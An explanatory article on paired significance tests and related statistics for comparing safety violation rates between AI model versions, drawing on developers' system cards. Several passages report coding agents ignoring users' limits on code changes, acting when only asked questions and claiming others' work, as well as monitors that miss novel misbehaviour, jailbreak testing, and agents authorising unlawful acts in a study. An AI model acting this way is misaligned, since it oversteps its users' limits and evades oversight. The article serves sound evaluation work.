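# Overlap coefficients, common-language effect sizes and significance tests in comparing the safety of two AI model versions

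## What is measured when two model versions are compared

In a safety evaluation of a language model, an evaluator sends the model a fixed list of requests and counts how many replies break a written policy. Developers run these tests before they release a model and again when they update it, because an update that makes a model better at programming may also make it more likely to explain how to hurt someone. Testing the old and new versions produces two lists of results, and the dispute is over which figures calculated from those lists should inform the decision to release.

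The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sought comments on draft guidance for automated testing until March 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### From a prompt to a label

AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has the typical parts of a safety benchmark. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a written standard that defines 12 hazard categories, a set of prompts meant to elicit responses in those categories, and an evaluator that labels each response "violating" or "nonviolating". Each test consists of one prompt and one response. The benchmark converts the percentage of violating responses into a grade from Poor to Excellent. According to MLCommons, a system is graded Poor if it produces more than three times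 as many violating responses as a reference system.

That percentage is the violation rate, the share of prompts on which a version gives a response that a grader judges to break the safety policy being tested. Some developers publish the complement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that accompanied the model's release, gives a "harmless response rate" over prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product puts before every conversation), the five models in its table score between 94.67% and 97.09%, so their violation rates run from about 3% to about 5%.

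A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random from weighted options. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely options. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and the requested instructions in another. A single response doesn't show how often the model would refuse, so *The Safety Operator* (2026), a study of how strongly models follow safety instructions, samples several responses to every prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

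The grader is a person or, increasingly, another language model, and much of the result depends on its instructions. HarmBench, a widely used classifier, classifies each response as harmful or not. Its rules, which *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reproduces, count a response as harmful even if it carries warnings, but exclude vague or very short responses. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively. In one flagged pattern, Fable 5.1 declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details, and many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have passed some of them, which would have lowered the violation rate without any change in the model.

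Graders also make mistakes, which distort the measured violation rate more when violations are rare. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) tested an automated grader on labelled responses. The grader's accuracy was high because most responses were safe, but it did poorly on a measure that gives the rare harmful class equal weight. For example, if a version truly violates on 40 prompts out of 2,000, a grader that wrongly flags one safe response in a hundred adds about 20 false violations to the 40 real ones.

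One remedy is to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its advice is mostly about capability tests but applies to safety tests too, and AILuminate already has people rate a small percentage of responses. *The Safety Operator* instead runs its grader five times on each response and takes the majority verdict, which guards against server failures and malformed verdicts but not against an error that the grader makes all five times.

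### Pass or fail, or a score

A yes-or-no verdict is the coarsest outcome a grader can return. StrongREJECT, which *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* uses alongside HarmBench, returns a score from 1 to 5. Evaluators often start with a graded score and reduce it to a coarser one. For example, the grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* predicts severity from 0 to 7. The study maps this to a scale from 0 to 3 and, for its pass-or-fail figures, treats any score above 0 as harmful.

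A pass-or-fail comparison misses changes in severity that don't cross the cutoff. Suppose the old version's response to a prompt has severity 1 and the new version's has severity 3. Both count as violations, so the comparison shows no change, although the response has become much worse. A shift from 0 to 1 does show up, and counts as much as a shift from 0 to 3. Intermediate labels partly solve this problem. When Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on election integrity, it counted "failed and borderline responses" together, which presupposes a grader that can tell a borderline response from a failed one.

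Repeated sampling also produces graded scores, but these measure the frequency of violations rather than their severity. A version that violates on three of ten responses to the same prompt scores 0.3 on that prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using these per-question averages where generating the extra responses is practical. The distinction between graded and pass-or-fail outcomes will matter because two of the proposed measures compare whole distributions of scores, and a pass-or-fail label has only two possible values.

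### The same prompts for both versions

Evaluators give both versions the same prompts because prompts differ in difficulty. If the versions received different lists, a gap in violation rates might reflect only the difference between the lists. A medical trial measures the same patients before and after treatment for the same reason. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) draws this parallel in a study of whether cheaper ways of running a model degrade it.

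Sharing the prompts also sharpens the comparison. Miller gives the algebra. With scores s for versions A and B on n prompts, the variance of the difference between their averages is

(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)) / n.

The last term, the covariance, is subtracted from the total, and it is large when the two versions tend to do badly on the same prompts. In Miller's worked example, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance without requiring more data. The correlation between two versions of one model should usually be at least that high, though a heavy change in training could lower it.

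The rest of the set-up has to stay fixed too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders in every comparison, but allows the prompt format to vary if the aim is to find a model's best performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. The developer therefore has to run the old version again instead of using archived results. The system prompt matters just as much. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate rises from 94.67% to 99.53%, an increase twice as large as the gap between the best and worst of the five models tested without a system prompt.

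A test can favour one version even when both receive the same prompts. OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's training, with attacks that were built to defeat its earlier models, and it notes that those models are expected to refuse less often. This gives the new version an advantage, so an improvement is weaker evidence of a gain in safety than it appears, and a deterioration is stronger evidence of a loss.

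Once both versions have answered the same prompts, every prompt falls into one of four cells. The letters follow Kübler and colleagues.

| | New version violates | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version violates** | both violate (a) | newly passing (c) |
| **Old version passes** | newly failing (b) | both pass (d) |

Outcomes recorded prompt by prompt are paired results. Of the n prompts, both versions violate on a, only the new version violates on b (the newly failing prompts), and only the old version violates on c (the newly passing prompts). The changed share, which some papers call the share of flips, is (b + c)/n. The old violation rate is (a + c)/n and the new one is (a + b)/n. Subtracting the old rate from the new one cancels a and leaves (b − c)/n, so the difference depends entirely on the prompts whose outcome changed.

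Newly failing and newly passing prompts cancel out, so the two violation rates alone don't show how many prompts changed outcome. Thirty newly failing prompts and ten newly passing ones give the same difference as sixty newly failing and forty newly passing.

### Three example tables

Three invented comparisons, each on 2,000 prompts with one response per version, serve as test cases from here on.

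| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version's violations | 40 (2.0%) | 40 (2.0%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| New version's violations | 60 (3.0%) | 60 (3.0%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| Both violate (a) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Newly failing (b) | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Newly passing (c) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Both pass (d) | 1,930 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Changed share | 40 (2.0%) | 100 (5.0%) | 100 (5.0%) |

A report that gave only violation rates would show the same result for Tables 1 and 2, a rise from 2.0% to 3.0%. In Table 1, the new version still fails most of the prompts that the old version failed, along with some new ones. In Table 2, it passes all of the prompts that the old version failed but fails 60 others. With 40 violations before and 60 after, the share of prompts whose outcome changes could be anywhere from 1.0%, if all 40 old failures persist, to 5.0%, if none do, as in Table 2. In Table 3, the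 violation rate is unchanged, but the two versions fail entirely different prompts.

Tables 2 and 3 are deliberately extreme, with no shared failures. If each version's violations fell on prompts at random and independently of the other's, we would expect about one shared failure in each table (40 × 60 / 2,000 = 1.2 in Table 2). There might be none between two models with nothing in common, or between two runs of one model whose rare failures are almost pure luck. Successive versions of a real model probably resemble Table 1 more often, because some prompts are hard for both. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models.

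### Chance in the difference

Even if the two versions were equally safe over all prompts of the kind the list represents, a run on 2,000 of those prompts would seldom give exactly equal counts. The p-value is the probability that two equally safe versions would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It is not the probability that the versions are equally safe, and it does not measure how much worse the new version is. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 5%. Kübler and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to this threshold.

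A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true difference. If the comparison were repeated many times with fresh prompts, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true difference. In the usual approximation, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed difference, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models. On 5,000 mathematics questions, the first model leads by 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. On 164 programming questions, it trails by 3.1 points, with an interval from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead. The programming gap is larger but less certain because it is based on far fewer questions.

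Both calculations assume the prompts are a random sample from a larger population, but safety prompts rarely are. OpenAI built its main production benchmark around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. An interval computed from such a benchmark applies only to prompts like those in it, and can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a violation.

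### The release decision

Updating a model commonly makes some results slightly worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a harmless response rate slightly lower than its predecessor's, and election-integrity results also slightly lower "but within the margin of error". Whoever decides whether such differences should delay a release needs to know whether the new version is really worse, by how much, on which prompts, and whether the difference matters. A single p-value addresses only the first of these questions.

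There are four main answers to what the evaluator should report:

- The first is a paired significance test, usually McNemar's, which uses only the prompts whose outcome changed, together with a confidence interval for the difference in violation rates.
- The second is a pair of effect sizes: the overlap coefficient, which is the area that the two score distributions share, and the common-language effect size, the probability that a random score from one version exceeds a random score from the other, with ties counted as half.
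- The third is the changed share, split into newly failing and newly passing prompts so that improvements cannot conceal new failures.
- The fourth is a test against a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that the decision-maker agrees in advance to accept, with separate attention to the severity of the violations.

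## How AI developers report safety changes between versions

AI developers publish their version comparisons in system cards, which Google calls model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) both have extensive sections on whether the model could help someone cause severe harm with biological agents or cyberattacks. Comparisons with the previous version on ordinary safety prompts are much shorter. In the cards for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they consist of a table and a few sentences.

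To judge an update from such a table, a reader would want the difference in violation rates, the uncertainty of that difference, the share of results that changed and the severity of the new failures. These tables usually give the difference, but the reader mostly has to guess the rest.

### Scores for both versions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares gpt-5.1-thinking, gpt-5.2-thinking, gpt-5.4-thinking and gpt-5.5 on nine categories of deliberately difficult prompts. The predecessor is therefore GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose scores come from its latest version and can differ slightly from those published at its launch. The metric, "not_unsafe", is the percentage of responses that do not break OpenAI's policy, so the violation rate is 100% minus this figure.

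| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking violation rate | GPT-5.5 violation rate | Difference (points) | Possible changed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 2.9% | 2.1% | −0.8 | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.0% | 0.7% | +0.7 | 0.7% |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 17.8% | −3.2 | 3.2% to 38.8% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 7.5% | +7.5 | 7.5% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 13.2% | +7.5 | 7.5% to 18.9% |
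| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.1% | +2.8 | 2.8% to 5.4% |
| Violence | 16.9% | 15.4% | −1.5 | 1.5% to 32.3% |
| Sexual | 6.7% | 7.5% | +0.8 | 0.8% to 14.2% |
| Sexual/minors | 3.4% | 5.9% | +2.5 | 2.5% to 9.3% |

The last column is calculated from the two rates in the same way as the limits for Tables 1 and 2, assuming each rate is based on one response per prompt.

GPT-5.5 has a higher violation rate than its predecessor in six of the nine categories. The rate roughly triples for self-harm and rises from zero to 7.5% for extremism. In its summary, OpenAI says the new model "performs on par with" the old one.

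The table reveals much more about individual prompts in some categories than in others. GPT-5.4 Thinking had no violations in extremism, so every prompt whose result changed is a new failure, and these make up exactly 7.5% of the prompts. In harassment, where both versions fail often, the 3.2-point improvement could have come with almost no new failures, or with new failures on 17.8% of the prompts and a larger number of new passes.

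The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's harmless response rates. The changed share between Claude Fable 5.1 and the best-scoring model in Anthropic's table, both without a system prompt, could be from 2.4% to 8.2%.

### A difference without the rates

Google DeepMind publishes less, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives only the differences from Gemini 3 Pro: +0.10% for text prompts, +0.11% for prompts in several languages and −0.33% for prompts with images. These are percentage points, so a rise from 2.0% to 3.0%, as in Table 1, would appear as +1.0%, not +50%.

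The plus and minus signs are easy to misread. Google DeepMind introduces the figures as increases or decreases "in performance", which would make +0.10% an improvement. A footnote confirms that positive is better, but only for the model's tone and its ability to follow instructions. Improvements are in green and regressions in red, but a plain-text copy doesn't show the colours.

Google DeepMind's later cards, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), mark the safety rows "Lower is better", so a plus sign means more violations. The 3.1 Pro card almost certainly follows the same convention, because it labels the two positive safety figures "non-egregious", which would make no sense for an improvement. If so, text and multilingual safety became very slightly worse and image safety slightly better. Google DeepMind's summary that the new model "outperforms" the old one on safety must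 then be based on the image result or on something outside the table.

On 2,000 prompts, an increase of 0.10 percentage points is a net gain of only two violations. The card doesn't include the number of prompts that changed outcome in each direction.

The multilingual violation rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 5.4 points higher than for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On 2,000 prompts, that would be a net increase of 108 violations, compared with 20 in Table 1. Google DeepMind writes that safety in non-English languages "regressed slightly". Two versions earlier, when the same measure improved by 5.45 points, it wrote that the new model "outperforms" its predecessor.

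Because Google leaves out the rates themselves, a reader can't tell whether the 5.4-point rise took the model from 1% to 6.4%, a sixfold increase, or from 20% to 25.4%, an increase of about a quarter. If both versions answered the same prompts once, at least 5.4% of the prompts are new failures, but the figure doesn't set a maximum. Adding up the changes across model cards doesn't help either, because Google DeepMind revises its prompts and automated graders over time and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

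The 3.8 Flash model card refers to the 3.7 Flash card for its evaluation approach, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to the 3.6 Flash card, so readers have to go back through earlier cards to find the method.

### "Not statistically significant"

OpenAI addresses the role of chance in the GPT-5.5 table in one sentence: "For most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." It doesn't identify the exceptions or give a sample size, named test or interval with the table. The sentence is hard to interpret without the number of prompts, because even a large regression can fail to reach significance when there are few prompts.

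Extremism shows how much depends on that missing number. The shortest list that can produce GPT-5.5's score of 0.925 has 40 prompts, with three violations. McNemar's test relies on the idea that if the two versions were equally safe, a changed prompt would be as likely to be newly passing as newly failing. If all the changed prompts are newly failing, five of them give a p-value of 6.25% and six give 3.1%. At a violation rate of 7.5%, five violations mean a list of 67 prompts and six mean a list of 80, so the same rise from zero to 7.5% is "not statistically significant" on 67 prompts but significant on 80.

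Testing each category separately can also miss a modest worsening spread over self-harm, sexual content and extremism, which a test of all the prompts together could detect. The card has no such overall test next to the table, so "on par" is a judgement about nine results rather than the result of a test.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's small regressions on image prompts as not statistically significant, and uses the same phrase for a regression on hateful images in the GPT-6 Astra card, published in September. For one evaluation, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, that card also includes 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

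Intervals like these are useful because they show roughly how precise each score is, but they don't give the uncertainty of the difference between the scores. In both Table 1 and Table 2, the 95% interval for the violation rate runs from about 1.4% to 2.6% for the old version and from about 2.3% to 3.7% for the new one. The differences are not equally certain, though, because their uncertainty depends on the number of changed prompts, which is 40 in Table 1 and 100 in Table 2. A reader who has only the two separate intervals can't tell the two cases apart.

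Anthropic's phrase "within the margin of error", used for the election-integrity results of Claude Opus 5.5, could refer to the margin for each version's score or for the difference between them. The distinction matters because the two scores' intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

An interval around a score doesn't account for the choice of which run to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra carried a disclaimer that its scores were the maximum at any effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into an answer. The best of several runs tends to beat a single run even if the settings make no difference, so a comparison is fair only if the old version gets as many tries. The disclaimer applied to the announcement, not the safety tables. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune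 that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### Reading the flagged responses

Developers have people review some of the flagged responses because graders make mistakes and a violation rate does not show how severe the violations are. Their findings can change how a figure should be interpreted.

In the GPT-5.5 table, for example, the violation rate for hate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Translating such text doesn't break its policy, so the grader was wrong to count those responses. The explanation is plausible, and only reading the responses can uncover this kind of error. However, OpenAI gives no corrected score, so readers can't check whether translations account for the whole rise. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored much better in the same category, which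 suggests that the new model handles translation requests differently, even if the policy permits what it does. The table has no footnote explaining the equally large rise in extremism.

On prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations produces false positives, possibly at different rates for the two models, and says it will investigate further.

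Google's account of its manual review is shorter. Google DeepMind expects its automated results to vary, so it checks flagged content for "egregious or dangerous material". It reports in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card has the same sentence, although its multilingual loss was about fifty times as large.

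That sentence combines two different findings. A false positive is not a violation, whereas a response that is "not egregious" can still break the policy. If nine in ten losses were false positives, the measured regression would be mostly an artefact of the grader, but if nine in ten were real but mild, the model would have become slightly less safe. Google DeepMind doesn't say how many responses its staff read, how the losses divided between the two groups, or where the line for "egregious" lies. "Overwhelmingly" also leaves open whether any of the losses were egregious violations.

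A review that concentrates on losses is also biased toward the new version. In Table 1, the old version has 40 violations and the new one has 60. Suppose reviewers read only the 30 newly failing responses and reject 20 of them as false positives. The new version then has 40 violations too, and the regression disappears. But if the grader was wrong about two thirds of those flags, it was probably wrong about many of the old version's flags too. Removing two thirds of the violations from both versions leaves about 13 for the old version and 20 for the new one, which is still about 50% more. A fair review would cover flagged responses from both versions, ideally without the reviewers knowing which version wrote each response. Neither the hate footnote nor Google's sentence indicates whether the reviewers did this.

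The most informative comparison in the GPT-5.5 card is of coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision. OpenAI took the opening parts of real internal sessions, had both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue from the same points, and used an automated monitor to rate each continuation for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several categories, but nearly all the misbehaviour was low severity. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

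Staff then sorted the flagged sessions by situation and type of behaviour. GPT-5.5 significantly more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits that users had set on code changes, or took action when the user had only asked a question. This breakdown shows what got worse and how bad it was, which the content-safety table doesn't. OpenAI still describes only the totals for each model, not how often the two models behaved differently when given the same starting point, although the design would allow it.

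OpenAI's reviewers mainly look at sessions that the monitor rates 3 or 4, so severity ratings also affect which sessions people read. The monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 real sessions that staff had labelled level 3, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline ones. OpenAI also simulated an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor would still have rated 95% of the level 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. This seriously limits comparisons between versions, because a new model may well fail in new ways, and those failures are the most likely to be rated just below the threshold for human review. OpenAI says it is building further stages to flag unusual cases at levels 1 and 2 for reviewers.

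### Estimates for ordinary traffic

To estimate how often violations would occur in ordinary use, OpenAI took recent, de-identified conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would be potential harassment violations. The company expects the actual rate to be lower because the estimate leaves out the filters and other safeguards around the model. On the difficult prompts, the rate was 17.8%, more than 300 times the estimate for ordinary use.

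The benchmark's difficult prompts reveal changes that would be hard to detect in ordinary traffic. At a rate of 0.056%, a sample of 2,000 ordinary replies would contain about one violation, and it would take about 71,000 replies to collect the 40 that the old version has in Table 1. The traffic estimate is useful because it indicates how common violations are in ordinary use, which the benchmark can't show.

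OpenAI calls the method experimental. As a check, it also had GPT-5.4 Thinking write new replies in its own past conversations. Because the model was the same, the rates should have matched those in the original conversations apart from chance, but they differed, and OpenAI acknowledges "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. A difference between two versions that is no larger than this gap is weak evidence of a change. OpenAI claims only that, in earlier research, the method could predict whether a model would bring very significant increases.

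### How the figures entered the decision

The cards give little information about what results would have stopped a release. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it tests the model without the surrounding safeguards to make sure that its behaviour "meets our safety bar", but doesn't quantify that bar. It also says Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before staff could use it widely inside the company. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind states that the model met "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which expert teams had set. These were absolute conditions for release, not comparisons with the previous version, but the card doesn't give the thresholds or the model's results against them. For the other content policies, it reports only that performance was similar to the predecessor's.

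The clearest record of a comparison that changed a model before release comes from SecureBio, an outside tester that studies biological risks. It received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the external biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, whereas the corresponding variant of GPT-6 Astra had shown refusals. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated variants on November 6. The new variant refused every request in the test, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

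The model had refused throughout when all the production safeguards were on, so testing only the finished product would have missed the regression. But a change from refusing to rarely refusing is obvious without a p-value, and the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done about a rise of one or two points.

Comparisons between versions can also determine how much testing a model receives. Google DeepMind did not repeat its full assessment of severe risks for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It relied on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash because, it said, the new version had no "material increases in performance" in the relevant areas. The model card gives no threshold for a material increase.

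## The case for a paired significance test with an interval

The main reason to run a significance test before interpreting a difference is that chance alone often produces one. Suppose 40 of 2,000 prompts change outcome, as in Table 1, and each change is as likely to be a new failure as a new pass. The two versions will then have the same measured violation rate in only 13% of comparisons. The new version will look worse in 44%, and in 21% its measured violation rate will be at least 0.3 percentage points higher, which is three times the change in text safety that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team that took every difference at face value would spend much of its time responding to rises caused by chance, and would credit its safety training with falls that were also due to chance.

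Current advice on this problem largely starts with Miller, who treats an evaluation as an experiment and applies methods that other sciences have used for decades. Miller recommends that evaluators calculate the difference between two models question by question, report its standard error and a 95% interval, and make both larger when questions come in related groups. Miller also recommends calculating beforehand how small a difference the evaluation can detect.

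Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results varies around the true value in a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this approach for benchmarks with thousands of items, but show that with fewer than a few hundred, it usually makes error bars too small. The problem is worse when violations are rare. GPT-5.4 Thinking had no violations in extremism, so the usual standard error, √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), is zero, as if the score were certain. If the list had 67 prompts, an exact 95% interval would run from 0% to 5.4%.

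For pass-or-fail comparisons, Kübler and colleagues avoid the approximation by using an exact version of McNemar's test. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) packages the main methods in a free software library that computes a test and an interval from a table of per-prompt results. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, concludes that the tools already exist but adoption is uneven, and the developers' system cards support this conclusion.

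### The exact test, step by step

Kübler and colleagues derive the exact form of McNemar's test from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The test uses b, the number of prompts that newly fail, and c, the number that newly pass.

1. Let P_b be the probability that a prompt is newly failing and P_c the probability that it is newly passing. The new violation rate minus the old one is P_b − P_c, so the versions are equally safe exactly when P_b = P_c.
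2. Keep only the changed prompts. The chance that one of them is newly failing is P_b/(P_b + P_c), which is one half if the versions are equally safe and more than one half if the new version is worse.
3. With m = b + c changed prompts and equally safe versions, b behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin. The probability of exactly k heads is C(m, k)/2^m, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of m.
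4. Add these probabilities from the observed b up to m. The sum is the one-sided p-value, the chance of at least this many new failures. Doubling it gives the two-sided p-value, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction.

In Table 1, the chance of 30 or more heads in 40 tosses is 0.0011, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.002. In Table 2, the chance of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses is 0.028, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.057. Table 3 has 50 changes each way and a p-value of 1.

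By the 5% convention, Table 1 shows a regression and Table 2 narrowly doesn't, but the result for Table 2 depends on which version of the test is used. Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided p-value because they are looking only for deterioration, and for Table 2 that is 0.028, which would count as significant. McNemar's original 1947 version compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with the chi-squared distribution and gives 0.046, which is also significant. The evalci library uses the exact test below 25 changed prompts and a corrected form of McNemar's approximation above that, which brings the p-value back to 0.057.

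An evaluator therefore has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the results. A one-sided test suits a release check, since an improvement in safety is no reason to delay a model. However, if the two versions are equally safe, a one-sided test falsely signals a regression twice as often as a two-sided test at the same 5% threshold.

Paired testing also works for severity scores and for averages over several responses. For each prompt, a computer randomly decides whether to swap the labels "old" and "new". It then recalculates the average difference, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as large as the observed difference. Kübler and colleagues found that this test gives almost the same p-values as the exact test on pass-or-fail data, and that on graded scores it detects more differences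 than a test that first reduces the scores to pass or fail.

### Why more changed prompts mean weaker evidence

Tables 1 and 2 both show a net increase of 20 violations, but the evidence in Table 2 is much weaker. If the versions are equally safe, the typical gap between new failures and new passes is the square root of the number of prompts whose result changed. That is about 6 prompts in Table 1 and 10 in Table 2, so an increase of 20 is about three times the typical gap in Table 1 but only twice the typical gap in Table 2.

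The variance formula expresses the same point. Score each prompt +1 if it is newly failing, −1 if it is newly passing and 0 if its outcome is unchanged. The average score is the difference in violation rates, and its variance is

[P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)²] / n.

The first two terms add up to the changed share. The squared term is tiny when the difference is small, so the variance is close to the changed share divided by the number of prompts.

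| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly failing / newly passing | 30 / 10 | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 |
| Rise in violation rate (points) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Exact two-sided p-value | 0.002 | 0.057 | 1 |
| Standard error, paired (points) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% interval, paired (points) | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.02 to 1.98 | −0.98 to 0.98 |
| Standard error if treated as independent (points) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

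The interval for Table 2 barely excludes zero even though the exact p-value is above 5%. The two can disagree near the 5% threshold because only the interval uses the bell-curve approximation.

The last row of the table shows how much pairing improves precision. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would calculate the same uncertainty for all three comparisons. In Table 1, where the versions share 30 failures, pairing cuts the variance by 59%. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 4,900 prompts for each version to get the same precision. The versions share no failures in Table 2, so pairing does not reduce the variance there.

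Pairing helps more when both versions fail often. For models that score about 50% and change outcome on about 10% of questions, Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the results as independent makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. In a real case they report, storing the intermediate results of Llama 3.1 8B at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points over 25,282 questions, with a paired standard error of 0.19 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.00002. Treating the same scores as independent raises the standard error to about 0.44, and the 95% interval for the drop then includes zero.

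In that case the changed share was 9.0%. Another low-precision variant of the model had a changed share of 8.7%, but its accuracy was practically the same as the original's and its p-value was 0.60. Kübler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test the direction of the changes instead of setting a limit on their number, particularly because an unchanged model also changes some answers when run again. Their argument is convincing for average accuracy, but it leaves out something important for safety, because 50 new passes fully offset the 50 new failures in Table 3 when the test is applied.

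The changed share also affects the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. If the true rise is one point, a two-sided test on 2,000 prompts detects it about 89% of the time when 2% of prompts change and only about half the time when 5% do. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance threshold, that number is about 7.85 times the variance of the per-prompt difference, divided by the square of the difference sought. Detecting a one-point rise takes about 1,560 prompts when 2% of prompts change (Table 1) and about 3,920 when 5% do (Table 2). Detecting a 0.1-point rise when 2% change takes about 157,000.

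Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts whose results are unlikely to change between versions, because a prompt with an unchanged result takes compute to run but adds no evidence. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which it was always right or always wrong. Dropping these cut the benchmark nearly in half and kept 86% of the changed questions for one degraded variant and 89% for another. This is sensible when the aim is to detect a drop in accuracy. It is risky in a safety evaluation because the lost changes were on questions where the original model had been completely consistent, and a new failure would be most alarming on a prompt that the old version always refused.

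### Prompts are the sample, not responses

The coin-toss argument assumes that each changed prompt is a separate toss. Evaluators can easily break this assumption by collecting many responses to few prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) provide a good illustration in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. They trained models on different written sets of principles and then placed each model in a fictional company as an email agent. An in-house expert has warned that a planned act is unlawful or unsafe, managers have overruled the warning, and the agent's task is to authorise the act. The test has ten such scenarios, each a single prompt, and each model answered every prompt about 240 times.

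Among the models built on Qwen3.5-35B, one trained to be subordinate to humans gave the authorisation in 63.0% of responses, compared with 8.5% for one trained on virtue ethics. The p-values for individual prompts range from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁵⁷. They are so small because 240 responses are plenty to establish how a model behaves on one prompt. Those responses don't establish how it would behave on a prompt outside the ten tested, so for the overall comparison Del Pinal and colleagues treated the test as ten paired differences, one per prompt. The p-value was still about 3 × 10⁻⁷, because the subordinate model did much worse on every prompt.

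The choice of unit mattered more with the models built on Mistral-Large. The subordinate model authorised the act in 82.9% of responses, and a model trained only to be helpful did so in 78.2%. The difference was significant on six of the ten prompts. Treating the 2,400 responses from each model as independent would give an overall p-value of about 0.00004. But the subordinate model ranged from 29 points worse to 17 points better depending on the prompt, and the test across the ten prompts gives a p-value of 0.30. The 95% interval runs from the subordinate model being about 5 points better to 14 points worse. The two models clearly behave differently on these prompts, but ten prompts are too few to establish which is safer in general.

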